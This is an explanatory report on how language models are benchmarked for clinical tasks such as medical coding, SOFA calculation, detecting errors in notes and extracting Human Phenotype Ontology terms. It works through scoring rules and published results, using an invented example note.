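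*Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that training on artificial notes raised Llama 3 70B's F1 score for exact ICD-10 codes from 0.18 to 0.70. For the broad category alone, the trained model scored 0.86. When it also had to locate the supporting text, it scored 0.63. The test notes were also artificial, and real notes have abbreviations, contradictions and copied text that may lower the score.

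The professional coders who produced the answer key may have used documents that the model doesn't receive. If so, even a perfect reader of the note would miss some codes.

### Clinical calculation

Doctors use formulas to judge how ill a patient is and how much of a drug to give. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can take the right values from a patient's note and calculate the result. One item describes a 70-year-old woman on a ventilator in intensive care, breathing 51% oxygen, and asks for her Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems. For the lungs, the model must divide the oxygen pressure in her blood by the fraction of oxygen she breathes. If the pressure were 80 mmHg, the ratio would be 80/0.51, or about 157, which scores 3 points for a patient on a ventilator. The model must then score the other five systems and add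 up the points.

The final number must match the reference exactly or fall within a set margin, depending on the question. A single misread value can make the whole answer count as wrong, and the score doesn't show whether the cause was a reading error, a wrong formula or bad arithmetic.

The models in MedHELM got only 11% to 35% of these questions right. Warner and colleagues report an average of 43.9% across a newer and more varied group of models, which averaged 78.4% on MedQA. These averages include both strong and weak models, so they don't show how well the best ones do. The models also worked without a calculator. A hospital could let the model pass the values to ordinary software, and the useful test would then be whether the model found the right values. For this reason, Warner and colleagues ran a separate version with a calculator and the programming language Python.

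### Detecting errors in notes

A model that reads notes could warn a doctor about mistakes, such as prescribing amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, to a patient whose note records a severe penicillin allergy. In MedHELM's version of the MEDEC benchmark, the model decides whether a note contains a medical error, and its score is the share of notes it classifies correctly.

The nine models scored between 52% and 69%, and random guessing would score about 50%. Warner and colleagues also use MEDEC, which they describe as a test of analysing and correcting notes. Correcting an error is a better test than detecting one, because a model can guess that a note is wrong without knowing why.

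Accuracy on this test is also a poor measure of how useful the warnings would be, because serious errors are presumably much rarer in a hospital than in a benchmark designed to test for them. Suppose 2% of notes contain an error, and a model is right 69% of the time whether or not a note contains one. In 1,000 notes, it would catch about 14 of the 20 errors but raise about 304 false alarms. Only about one warning in 23 would be real, and doctors would soon ignore them.

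### Which tasks are worth adding?

A neglected task deserves a benchmark if it meets four criteria:

- Clinicians or hospitals actually do it, so a better score could save time or prevent harm.
- Someone can check the answer against the record, a rule or a calculation.
- The best models still make enough mistakes for the scores to differ.
- It requires an ability that exams don't already measure.

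The plain questions in EHRNote-ChatQA show why the third criterion matters. They come from real records and have checkable answers, but GPT-5.4 already gets 98.3% of them right. On the fourth criterion, Kim and Yoon found a weak link between MedQA scores and information extraction, which is a reason to favour tasks that involve searching a record.

| Task | Real use | Checkable answer | Headroom for the best models | Ability that exams miss |
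|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts in long records | Yes | Yes, if the key allows several readings | Yes, mainly in omissions and citing evidence | Yes |
| Diagnosis and billing codes | Yes | Yes, if the note supports every code | Likely, but shown only for older or smaller models | Yes |
| Clinical calculation | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Partly |
| Errors in notes | Yes | Yes, for known errors | Unknown | Partly |

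Finding facts in long records is the only one of the four tasks that clearly meets every criterion. But the evidence that models have room to improve on it comes from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and their contemporaries, and companies have released stronger models since. Medical coding meets three criteria and probably the fourth, especially if the test includes a code list and real notes.

The case for calculation and error detection is weaker. Both rely partly on knowledge that exams cover, such as which treatment suits a disease, and the low MedHELM scores come from models that are now well out of date. Testing whether the current leading models still struggle would not cost much. Bedi, Cui and colleagues estimated that running all 37 of their benchmarks, of which these two tasks are a small part, cost at most $1,850 per model.

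## What is phenotype extraction, and how is it scored?

Phenotype extraction combines two neglected tasks, finding facts in a patient's notes and assigning codes to them. The facts are the patient's abnormal features, such as short stature or seizures. The codes come from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), the vocabulary geneticists use to look for the cause of a rare disease.

### What the terms are for

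Sequencing a patient's genes reveals thousands of variants, or differences from the usual sequence, and often only one or two of them explain the disease. Software can rank the variants, placing one higher if it lies in a gene known to cause a disease with features similar to the patient's. *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* lists 19 free tools that do this, including Exomiser. All of them need the patient's features as HPO terms.

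HPO terms make a large difference to the ranking of variants. *Integration of Machine Learning-Based Pathogenicity Prediction and Phenotype Matching Improves Variant Prioritization* tested a tool called DiagAI on 196 patients whose disease-causing variant was already known. DiagAI ranked that variant first in 42% of cases without HPO terms and 74% with them. A list of 20 candidate genes included the right one in 93% of cases without the terms and 97% with them, so the main benefit was that a scientist would have fewer wrong candidates to check first. However, NSHCS's *Using the HPO in a clinical context*, a British guide for clinicians, warns that incorrect or incomplete information can cause an analysis to miss relevant findings.

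Geneticists and genetic counsellors still compile phenotype lists by hand, according to *Extraction of Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) Concepts from Clinical Notes* (Larsen, Campbell and colleagues). That can mean a lot of reading. In *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes*, Shyr, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 143 patients with undiagnosed diseases at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. These patients had 16,357 notes from before their specialist evaluation began, an average of about 114 each. Clinicians described the typical patient with 17 terms.

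### How the HPO works

Each HPO term has a name, an identifier and usually a definition and some synonyms. For example, "fever" and "pyrexia" both map to HP:0001945. PubDictionaries (2024) lists 39,555 names and synonyms from one HPO release. The numbers have no medical meaning. HP:0001252 is Hypotonia (low muscle tone) and HP:0001250 is Seizure, so a model that gets one digit wrong can report a completely different feature.

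The terms form a hierarchy in which each is a more specific case of its parent or parents. Köhler, Øien and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding Clinical Data with the Human Phenotype Ontology for Computational Differential Diagnostics*, give the example of Saccular aortic arch aneurysm, which is a kind of Aortic arch aneurysm, which is a kind of Thoracic aortic aneurysm. If a term describes a patient, all of its ancestors do too, which Human Phenotype Ontology's *Rules For Good HPO Structure* calls the true-path rule. The rule doesn't work in reverse, since most people with an aortic aneurysm don't have the saccular kind in the arch.

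The top term in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is Phenotypic abnormality, which has 23 branches below it, such as the nervous system and the eye. The branches include findings that a doctor cannot see or feel. Dohi, Takatsuki and colleagues sorted the most specific terms in 16 branches by hand for *Examining HPO by organ and system to facilitate practical use by clinicians* (2024). A physical examination could reveal 93.1% of those terms for the head and neck but only 4.6% for the blood. A model that ignores laboratory results and scans will therefore miss most terms in branches such as the blood.

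The HPO now has roughly 20,000 terms of its own. OBO Foundry (2026) counts 22,064 in the February 2026 release, of which about a tenth come from other vocabularies. Ontobee's *Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO)* lists 32,772 for the September release because it includes all imported terms. In 2019, Köhler and colleagues counted just over 14,900. As the HPO grows, an older answer key may contain a general term where a newer release offers a specific one, so a benchmark has to state which release it uses.

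The HPO has become the standard vocabulary for this work. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* (Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2023) reports that almost all diagnostic tools in clinical genetics use it, and that it describes the features of more than 8,100 rare diseases.

The Human Phenotype Ontology guide *How to choose HPO terms for data entry* tells clinicians to pick the most specific term that fits and to start with perhaps five to seven major abnormalities. Clinicians must also judge which abnormalities matter. Köhler and colleagues would include mild scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, for a patient with several skeletal abnormalities, but perhaps not for someone with no others. A clinician's list is therefore a selection from the notes, and a model that returns every abnormality will include true findings that the clinician left out.

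### One note, step by step

Suppose a model receives this invented note:

"Girl aged three, short for her age. Floppy on examination. Head circumference 44.5 cm. No seizures. Father born with a cleft palate."

The model first has to find the phrases that describe a feature. The phrases here are short and plain, but doctors often describe a feature without using its name. For example, Shyr and colleagues found the HPO term Short foot expressed as "both feet appear to be small".

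Next, the model must classify each feature in the note as present or absent. The girl has no seizures, so Seizure does not belong on her list. Some negations are harder to interpret. *PheNormGPT* uses data from the BioCreative VIII competition, including an examination note that reads "normal lips, tongue, high palate". "Normal" applies to the lips and tongue but not the palate, so the only abnormality is High palate. The full dataset has 3,136 short observations like this one, from 1,652 children.

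The model also has to work out who has each feature. The cleft palate is the father's, so it belongs in the family history and not in the girl's own list of features. It could still help a geneticist, because she may have inherited the same condition in another form.

Larsen and colleagues call a feature direct if the note names it and inferred if the reader has to derive it by combining or interpreting findings. A feature that appears only as a number has to be inferred. For example, a head circumference of 44.5 cm is about 4 cm below average for a three-year-old girl and more than two standard deviations below it, which meets the usual definition of Microcephaly, an unusually small head. To infer this, the model has to compare the measurement with what is normal for the girl's age and sex. CFDE's *Short stature (Phenotype)* gives a similar cut-off for short stature, a height more than two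 standard deviations below the mean or below the third percentile. If the note had listed only her height, the model would have had to infer short stature too.

The last step is normalization, which assigns an identifier to each remaining feature. "Short for her age" becomes Short stature, and "floppy" becomes Hypotonia. In an example from Shyr and colleagues, "near sighted" becomes HP:0000545, Myopia.

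Suppose the model gets some of these steps wrong and returns four terms:

| Words in the note | Right term for the girl | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short for her age | Short stature (HP:0004322) | Short stature |
| Floppy | Hypotonia (HP:0001252) | Hypotonia |
| Head circumference 44.5 cm | Microcephaly (HP:0000252) | Missed |
| No seizures | None | Seizure (HP:0001250) |
| Father born with a cleft palate | None | Cleft palate (HP:0000175) |

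Older programs mainly match text to terms. The simplest look up every phrase in a dictionary of HPO names and synonyms. This is fast, but it would return Seizure and Cleft palate for this note because both names appear in it. PhenoTagger adds BioBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical text, to catch wording that the dictionary lacks. PhenoBERT uses one neural network to pick candidate terms from the hierarchy and another to judge how well each candidate fits the phrase. These programs remain in use. *Overview of CHIP 2026 Shared Task 1* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition in which PhenoTagger was the baseline that contestants had to beat, and the three teams it profiles all built on PhenoTagger.

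### Precision, recall and F1

Two of the model's four terms are right, so its precision is 2/4, or 0.50. It found two of the girl's three features, so its recall is 2/3, or about 0.67. With two correct terms, two wrong ones and one missed,

F1 = (2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 2 + 1) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57.

Accuracy would be useless here because it wouldn't distinguish the model from one that returned nothing. Both would make the wrong decision on only three of the HPO's about 20,000 terms, so both would be more than 99.9% accurate. F1 avoids this by ignoring the thousands of terms that the model correctly left out.

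F1 also treats all mistakes alike, although they have different causes and remedies. Larsen and colleagues divide wrong terms into two kinds. A mapping error is a real feature given an identifier that is wrong or doesn't exist. A hallucination is a feature that the patient's record doesn't support, including reversed negations and relatives' features. Both wrong terms in the example are hallucinations by this definition, even though the model took the words from the note.

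A mapping error usually lowers F1 more than a hallucination does because, like the wrong diabetes code described earlier, it counts as both a wrong term and a missed one. If the model had given the girl's low muscle tone a non-existent identifier, F1 would have fallen from 0.57 to 0.29. A tool that looks up identifiers could fix that mistake, but it would not stop the model from recording her father's cleft palate as hers.

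### Why published scores are hard to compare

The same answer can earn very different F1 scores, depending on what the scorer counts as correct. Scorers differ first in how exactly a term must match. Zhu and colleagues accepted only the correct identifier in their competition. Larsen and colleagues also accepted a parent or child of the right term, and any term they judged clinically equivalent.

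Suppose the girl were much shorter, so the answer key had Severe short stature. A model that returned Short stature would be correct, since anyone with the severe form has the general one, but exact scoring would mark it wrong. Returning Severe short stature for a girl only slightly below the cut-off would be a worse mistake, because the note doesn't support that severity. A rule that gives equal credit to parent and child terms treats these two answers alike.

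Scorers also have to decide how many steps up or down the hierarchy to allow. Disease Ontology lists Severe short stature as a kind of Proportionate short stature, which is a kind of short stature according to MedGen's *Proportionate short stature*. Short stature is two steps away from Severe short stature, so a rule that allowed only one step would reject it. The hierarchy also isn't always reliable. Disease Ontology links Severe short stature to achondroplasia, a condition in which the limbs are short compared with the trunk. Under the true-path rule, this link would wrongly imply that people with achondroplasia have proportionate short stature.

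A second difference is whether the score covers a patient or a document. Zhu and colleagues used 200 research articles describing 506 patients. For one part of the competition, systems had to find every feature in an article, no matter who had it. For the other, they had to list the features of a named patient. Under the first rule, the father's cleft palate would be a correct answer. If the annotators also marked only features named in words, the missing microcephaly would no longer count as a mistake. The model's four terms would then score as follows:

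| Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The girl's features, exact term | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| The girl's features, exact term, if the key has Severe short stature | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Everyone's features | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Everyone's features, named in words only | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |

Extraction from whole documents can be scored at the mention level or the document level. At the mention level, a system must find every occurrence of a feature and mark exactly the right words. At the document level, it only needs to list each term once. A feature that a doctor mentions ten times therefore counts ten times in the first score and once in the second.

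There are two ways to average F1 across patients. Suppose a model returns 20 terms for a patient with 20 features and gets 16 right, then returns two terms for a patient with two features and gets both wrong. The micro-average pools all the terms and gives an F1 of 0.73. The macro-average takes the mean of the two patients' scores, 0.80 and 0, and gives 0.40. The macro-average shows more clearly when a model fails on patients with few recorded features.

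These choices also affect real scores. The winning system in the competition scored 0.77 by mention, 0.83 by document, 0.71 by micro-average and 0.65 by macro-average.

The mix of examples also affects scores. Zhu and colleagues used articles in which only 435 of more than 15,000 mentions are negated, so a system could ignore negation and lose few points. Such a system would do worse on the four notes that Larsen and colleagues invented, which deliberately include denied symptoms and relatives' features.

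Finally, the answer key may come from the text or from a clinician's judgment of the patient. Shyr and colleagues used terms that specialists had chosen for each patient, but gave the model only notes from before the specialists' evaluation. Some of those terms described findings from examinations that the notes didn't record, so even a perfect reader would have missed them. The model was also marked wrong for listing a common symptom such as nausea if the specialists had left it out, even when the patient had it. Both effects lower the highest attainable score, just as faulty questions do on MedQA.

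### Ontology similarity and the Lin measure

Instead of marking each term right or wrong, a scorer can measure how close it is to the right one in the hierarchy. Shyr and colleagues used the Lin measure as their main result. It depends on how informative each term is, which in turn depends on how rare it is:

IC(t) = −log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of diseases in the HPO's records that have the feature t or a more specific form of it. A feature found in one disease in eight has an information content (IC) of 3, and one found in one disease in 64 has an IC of 6. The similarity of two terms a and b is

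Lin(a, b) = 2 × IC(c) / (IC(a) + IC(b)),

where c is the most informative ancestor that they share. A term counts as its own ancestor, so two identical terms score 1.

Suppose the right term is Severe short stature, with an IC of 6, and the model returns Short stature, with an IC of 3. (These values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) The most informative ancestor they share is Short stature itself, so the similarity is

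2 × 3 / (6 + 3) ≈ 0.67.

If the model returned Seizure instead, the only shared ancestor would be Phenotypic abnormality. Every disease in the records has some abnormality, so p is 1, the IC is 0 and the similarity is 0.

A scorer can compare two lists by matching each term with the most similar one in the other list and averaging the similarities. This is fairer to near misses, but it can also reward mistakes. In the worked note, the model missed the girl's microcephaly and wrongly attributed her father's cleft palate to her. Both terms are abnormalities of the head. If half of all diseases affect the head (an IC of 1), and the two terms have ICs of 3 and 4, their similarity is 2/7, or about 0.29. The model would therefore get some credit for microcephaly, even though it missed it. The average over the girl's three features would be at least 0.76, compared with a recall of 0.67.

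A similarity score therefore tends to be higher than F1 for the same output. In one analysis by Shyr and colleagues, the best system scored 0.76 on similarity and 0.50 on F1.

A similarity of 0.76 is also hard to interpret without knowing how closely two experts would agree. *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (2026) provides such a comparison for a related task, describing the anatomy of different species. It scored the models and three trained human curators against the same answer key, which shows whether a model's score falls within the human range. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians often choose different HPO terms too, so clinical benchmarks would benefit from the same comparison.

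The most practical test is whether the terms help find the right gene. To evaluate *Pheno+*, a tool that helps clinicians choose terms from the health record, a neonatologist used it to list features for 17 patients with known genetic diagnoses. The researchers then compared how often Exomiser ranked the right gene first with and without those terms. This kind of test gives more weight to mistakes that affect the diagnosis, but it needs many patients. With only 17, the terms would have to move the right gene into first place in at least six cases for McNemar's test to find a significant difference, even if they never made a ranking worse.

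### Cohort phenotyping is a different task

Researchers also use "phenotyping" to mean finding all the patients in a database who have a certain condition or treatment. *SHREC* (Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) calls this computational phenotyping. Hospitals use it, for example, to recruit patients for trials or monitor the quality of care.

In phenotype extraction, a model has to find which of thousands of possible terms apply, without being told which ones to look for. The task is narrower when researchers choose the condition in advance, because the model only has to decide whether each patient meets the definition. Pungitore and colleagues, for example, sorted intensive care patients by the kind of breathing support they had received. To count as having been on an invasive ventilator, a patient needed at least two records of the ventilator and at least one of a drug used with it.

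Cohort phenotyping is also scored differently, often by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.85 therefore measure different things. A model asked only whether the girl in the invented note has seizures could correctly answer no without noticing that her head is small.

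## How well do language models extract phenotypes?

When they can use a tool to search the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), the best language models tested so far find most of the features that a clinical note states plainly, and they seldom choose a wrong code. Without the tool, they often identify a finding correctly but give it the wrong code. They have difficulty with features that a reader has to infer, with or without the tool. The evidence comes mostly from small or artificial sets of notes, and the newest models tested on the whole task date from late 2025.

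### What a search tool changes

Larsen and colleagues compared the same models with and without access to the HPO. Two clinical geneticists wrote four notes modelled on real patients. The notes included measurements and laboratory values that implied features not named in the text. Five models each extracted phenotypes from every note at least 50 times relying on memory and at least 50 times with a search tool, for more than 2,000 runs in all. A clinical geneticist checked the output against the notes.

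A model sends the tool a phrase such as "low muscle tone" and gets back the 15 HPO entries whose names and synonyms best match it, with their identifiers. A model that reads "floppy" may therefore still have to turn it into medical language before it can find Hypotonia.

| Model | F1 from memory | F1 with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
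| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 0.59 | about 0.75 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The figures for Gemini follow from the other models' scores and the mean, assuming that each model did the same number of runs.

Most of the improvement came from fewer mapping errors, in which a real feature is given the wrong code. The rate of these errors fell from 40.9% to 7.8%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 19.2% to 0.04%. Average precision rose from 56% to 90%.

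With precision that high, the remaining errors must be mainly omissions. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives the recall that goes with an F1 of 0.72 and a precision of 0.90:

recall = (F1 × precision) / (2 × precision − F1) = (0.72 × 0.90) / (1.80 − 0.72) = 0.60.

This is approximate because both inputs are averages over many runs, but it suggests that the models still missed about two in five features. The same calculation gives a recall of about 0.39 for the runs from memory.

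The models did much worse on features they had to infer than on those named in the note. With the search tool, the mean F1 was 0.34 for inferred features and 0.76 for named ones. From memory, the scores were 0.20 and 0.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on inferred features, with an F1 of 0.53. In the earlier example of the three-year-old girl, a search tool could supply the code for Microcephaly, but the model would first have to notice that her head was small for her age.

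A model can also infer too much. Larsen and colleagues counted it as a hallucination when a model was given "systolic murmur" (an extra sound as the heart contracts) and returned a specific heart defect that no scan had confirmed. The tool did not significantly increase hallucinations, although the p-value of 0.08 leaves some doubt.

The study's 2,000 runs used only four notes, a small sample for judging whether the result applies to other patients. Fifty readings of one note mostly measure how consistent a model is, but the significance tests treated them as separate observations. Precision and recall improved on all four notes, but if the tool made no difference, the results on all four would still change in the same direction one time in eight. The effect is credible mainly because there is a clear reason for it and other studies have found it too. Its size could be quite different on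 another four notes.

Larsen and colleagues also tested the phenotype extractor in the health record software from Epic, a large US supplier. They entered each note into five simulated patient charts. Epic's tool, which also uses a language model, had high precision but low recall. It found only 2.4% of the inferred features, compared with up to 45% for the models with HPO search. They suggest that its cautious approach may suit long records, where false findings would accumulate, but that a specialist looking for a rare disease might prefer a longer list that misses fewer features.

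### Why models forget the codes

HPO identifiers have no medical meaning, so a model can't derive the identifier for ataxia (poor coordination) from medical knowledge. The name and identifier must have appeared together in its training data, preferably many times.

Such pairs are rare in print. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. On average, an HPO term's name appeared there 30,903 times and its identifier 1.1 times. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B the exact name of each of 18,988 terms and asked for the identifier. GPT-4o got 8.8% right and Llama 9.3%.

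A term's frequency of use best predicted whether a model gave the correct code. About 40% of the terms had never been used to describe a disease in the HPO's records, and the models got only 0.3% of those right. That leaves an accuracy of about 15% on the other terms. A term's length and its depth in the hierarchy made little difference.

Hier and colleagues used these properties to predict which terms a model would get wrong. Their predictions were right 93% to 95% of the time, only slightly better than the 91% they would have gotten by predicting failure for every term. The AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95 is stronger evidence that the properties distinguish the terms a model gets right from those it gets wrong.

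Models also did better on identifiers that start with three zeros. Hier and colleagues suggest that these identifiers are easier to learn because of how models split numbers into pieces. But low numbers also tend to belong to older terms, which have had more time to appear in print.

Scores on the whole vocabulary overstate how often models would fail on real notes, because doctors mention common features far more often than obscure ones. *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* (Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,820 signs and symptoms from descriptions of inherited neurological diseases. From memory, GPT-4o gave the right term and code for 62% of them. When it was wrong, it had usually given the right term, or a close one, with the wrong code.

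Giving GPT-4o a list of 20 candidate terms with their codes raised its accuracy to 85%. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, rose from 51% to 88%. GPT-4o's advantage had come from having memorized more codes, so it disappeared when the codes were supplied.

The program that supplied the candidate terms was right only 69% of the time on its own, which left room for the language model to improve on its choices. For "pale fundi", meaning that the backs of the eyes look pale, the program's first choice was Pale eyelashes, while GPT-3.5 Turbo picked Depigmented fundus from the same list. These results somewhat overstate performance, because an expert had already removed 203 phrases as too vague or malformed to code.

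Newer models still make mistakes in the mapping step. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OntologyAligner*, combined a search of the HPO with a language model that chooses among the results, and tested the system on 13,390 phrases from seven datasets. It chose the right term for 86.8% of them. Its accuracy was 99.9% when the phrase exactly matched an HPO name or synonym, but only 58.1% when the two had no words in common.

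This seems to conflict with Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero mapping error rate. Part of the difference probably comes from how answers were marked. Larsen and colleagues accepted a parent or child of the right term, whereas Song and colleagues generally required the exact term in the answer key. In one of their examples, a patient's homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, was "persistently elevated". The system's language model first chose Abnormal circulating homocysteine concentration. This was true, but it counted as wrong because the key had the more specific term for a high level.

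### Whose feature is it?

A model can code every feature correctly and still assign one to the wrong person. The main test of this is the CHIP 2026 shared task, a competition that Zhu and colleagues ran at the China Health Information Processing Conference. It used 200 research articles from the PatientPheX dataset, with 80 for training, 20 for development and 100 for the final test.

The best system averaged 0.7389 across the four F1 scores given earlier, compared with 0.6552 for the organisers' baseline. It scored lower on the two for listing a named patient's features than on the two for finding features anywhere in an article.

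Attribution is difficult partly because an article may refer to one person in several ways. For example, "patient one" in the opening paragraph may appear in the results as "II.1", a position in a family tree. The paragraph that describes the patient's seizures may use neither name. The baseline searched up to 500 characters on each side of a feature, so it could miss a name that appeared further back.

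The lower scores reflect missed and miscoded features as well as confusion between patients. But the winner improved most over the baseline on attribution, with F1 gains of 0.12 and 0.13, compared with 0.05 and 0.04 for finding features. Much of the baseline's difficulty was therefore avoidable.

These results don't show what frontier models can do, because the organisers limited each model to 10 billion parameters. Teams could combine models, and the winner used two language models of about 8 billion parameters each and several smaller programs. A larger model that can read the whole article at once might keep track of the patients much better. The competition also used published articles, which are more carefully written than hospital notes and more likely to describe several patients together.

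### Results on real notes

Shyr and colleagues tested their system, RARE-PHENIX, on the 16,357 notes of their 143 Vanderbilt patients. The system uses a language model to mark the features in the text, matches each one to an HPO term from a list of ten candidates, and then ranks the terms by how likely a specialist would be to select them. The team developed it with data from 2,671 patients at 11 other centres.

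For the 50 highest-ranked terms, RARE-PHENIX had a similarity of 0.70 to the specialists' lists, compared with 0.58 for the older program PhenoBERT. Shyr and colleagues put PhenoBERT's terms through the same ranking step, so the difference comes from extraction and matching. The matching step mainly removed wrong terms, raising precision before ranking from 0.25 to 0.43 while recall stayed at about 0.70.

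RARE-PHENIX's 0.70 comes from its best version, which used Llama 2 70B, a very old model from 2023. Versions with newer Llama models and GPT-4o did worse. The comparison with GPT-4o isn't fair, because the Llama models had extra training for the task, while GPT-4o got only instructions and examples.

Clinicians reviewed 271 features that the system had missed. They attributed only 3% to a failure to extract something the notes clearly documented, and the other 97% to how doctors write notes. Some of these features weren't in the notes, but others were there in different words. For example, the system missed "Failure to thrive" where a doctor had written "severe growth retardation". A geneticist who needs that term would count this as a miss, so the 3% understates how much the system could improve.

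The number of notes is also a misleading measure of the sample, because a minority of patients accounted for most of them. Half of the patients had 18 notes or fewer, while the average was 114.

Models do better when they can choose from a short list of features and don't have to supply codes. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, gave 100 neurology notes to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each of 17 problems, such as weakness or falls, was present. A senior neurologist and a pre-medical student answered the same questions, and the neurologist then settled their disagreements to produce the answer key.

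GPT-5.2 had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.80, with a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.73. Out of 1,700 decisions, GPT-5.2 differed from the key on 105, the student differed from it on 93 and the neurologist on 72. The human annotators had an advantage, because the key came from their answers and anything both of them missed counted as absent. When the researchers reviewed the 83 problems that GPT-5.2 had apparently reported in error, they judged 45 to be probably correct.

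Counting those 45 as correct would reduce GPT-5.2's errors to 60. As a final score, 60 would be too generous, because the researchers did not recheck the features the model left out or the answers that matched the key. In some of its real errors, the model guessed a symptom from a drug on the patient's medication list or reported a problem that had since resolved.

*Extracting Breast Cancer Phenotypes from Clinical Notes* (Faiz, Shehzad and colleagues, 2026) uses "phenotype" more loosely, for facts such as tumour size, stage and hormone receptors. It compares Llama 3 8B with an older system that uses a cancer vocabulary and hand-written rules. On 150 notes, their F1 scores were practically equal, at 91.3% and 91.2%. But the older system returned nothing for 27 notes, and its score leaves those out. If every missing answer counts as wrong, its accuracy falls from 85% to 70%, against 86% for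 Llama. The model was small and the task did not involve HPO codes, so the results are better evidence about simple form-filling than about finding rare features.

### From features to a diagnosis

A hospital that extracts phenotypes to find the cause of a disease could also ask the language model for the diagnosis. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compared seven language models with Exomiser on 5,213 published cases. Exomiser normally also uses a patient's genetic variants, but here it received only the phenotypes. It ranked the right diagnosis first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model.

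The prompts came from features that people had already coded, so this tested diagnosis rather than extraction. The result supports using a language model to extract HPO terms from the notes and a conventional program to rank the possible causes from those terms.

The choice of test cases may partly explain Exomiser's lead. Programs of this kind compare a patient with profiles of known diseases, and curators take many of those profiles from published case reports. If the test cases come from the same reports, the program may be comparing a patient with a description of that same patient.

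*Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for Phenomizer, a similar program. In 74.6% of 10,348 published cases, the disease profile drew on the same case report that described the patient, and in 19.6% it came entirely from that report. Removing the evidence found only in that report cut the share of cases in which Phenomizer ranked the right disease first from 44.8% to 12.2%.

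That correction can go too far. If only one report describes a disease, removing it leaves the program with nothing to match, but a doctor with a new patient would still have that report. The true figure for new patients is probably between the two. Jiang and colleagues did not run the same test on Exomiser, so the size of any similar advantage it had is unknown. The language models may also have read some of the case reports during training.

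Newer models may already do better than Exomiser on the rarest diseases. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked the right disease first in 18.6% of cases involving diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, and in 22.4% with reasoning turned on. Exomiser, again without genetic data, scored 13.3%, but in this mode it ranks genes rather than diseases, so the scores aren't quite comparable. The team's own program for matching features to disease profiles scored 25.6%, though its lead over DeepSeek could be due to chance.

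The two kinds of system also make different mistakes, so combining them can help. When Jiang, Peng and colleagues merged Phenomizer's list with a language model's, the right disease came first more often, by an average of 7.9 percentage points across eight openly available models.

A slightly wrong HPO term may also hurt a diagnosis less than it hurts the F1 score. In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2026), six models listed typical features of 10,892 diseases. The lists contained few of the exact terms curators chose, although many were close in meaning. Yet the diagnostic program LIRICAL ranked diseases for 8,000 patients nearly as well with the models' lists as with the curators' lists. These lists described diseases rather than patients, but slightly wrong terms in a patient's list could be similarly harmless.

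### Is it a good benchmark?

Phenotype extraction is real clinical work, and it requires close reading that exams barely test. It is less clear how much the best models can still improve, or whether the existing answer keys could measure that improvement.

In the experiment by Larsen and colleagues, a search tool closed about half of the gap between the models' average score from memory and a perfect score. As with billing codes, a benchmark without such a tool would largely measure how well models remember codes.

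The instructions can matter as much as the tool. In *RDMA*, Wu, Sun and Cross (2025) found that GPT-5 and four other models scored zero when they had to supply HPO codes from memory. The closely related GPT-5.1 scored 0.62 from memory in the experiment by Larsen and colleagues. The two studies used different texts, but that can't plausibly explain a score of zero. Wu, Sun and Cross mention the lack of structured prompting, which suggests the zeros reflect how they asked for the codes.

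Their main experiment raises a different problem, because a stronger model did no better than a weaker one. They built a system that extracts features sentence by sentence, searches the HPO and checks each result, and tested it on 116 published case reports. The system had an F1 of 0.646 with GPT-5 and 0.657 with Mistral 24B, which is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The margins of error were about 0.04 and 0.03, so the two are tied.

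Song and colleagues found only small differences between newer models. On a sample of 2,100 phrases, their system was right 88.6% of the time with Claude Opus 5, 87.7% with GPT-5.6-sol and 87.2% to 87.5% with two DeepSeek models. Claude's lead over GPT-5.6-sol was statistically significant, but neither DeepSeek model differed significantly from GPT-5.6-sol. Scores this close together and this far below the maximum look more like what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation than like saturation. The models may share a weakness that future ones will overcome, or the answer key may prevent any model from scoring much higher.

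The case reports contain evidence for both explanations. About 27% of their 1,813 features were only implied, and these made up a disproportionate share of the omissions. The system also failed to match "decreased visual acuity" to the HPO term Reduced visual acuity, an error that better models should avoid. But it also lost marks for finding features that the human annotators had overlooked, including a thyroid cancer.

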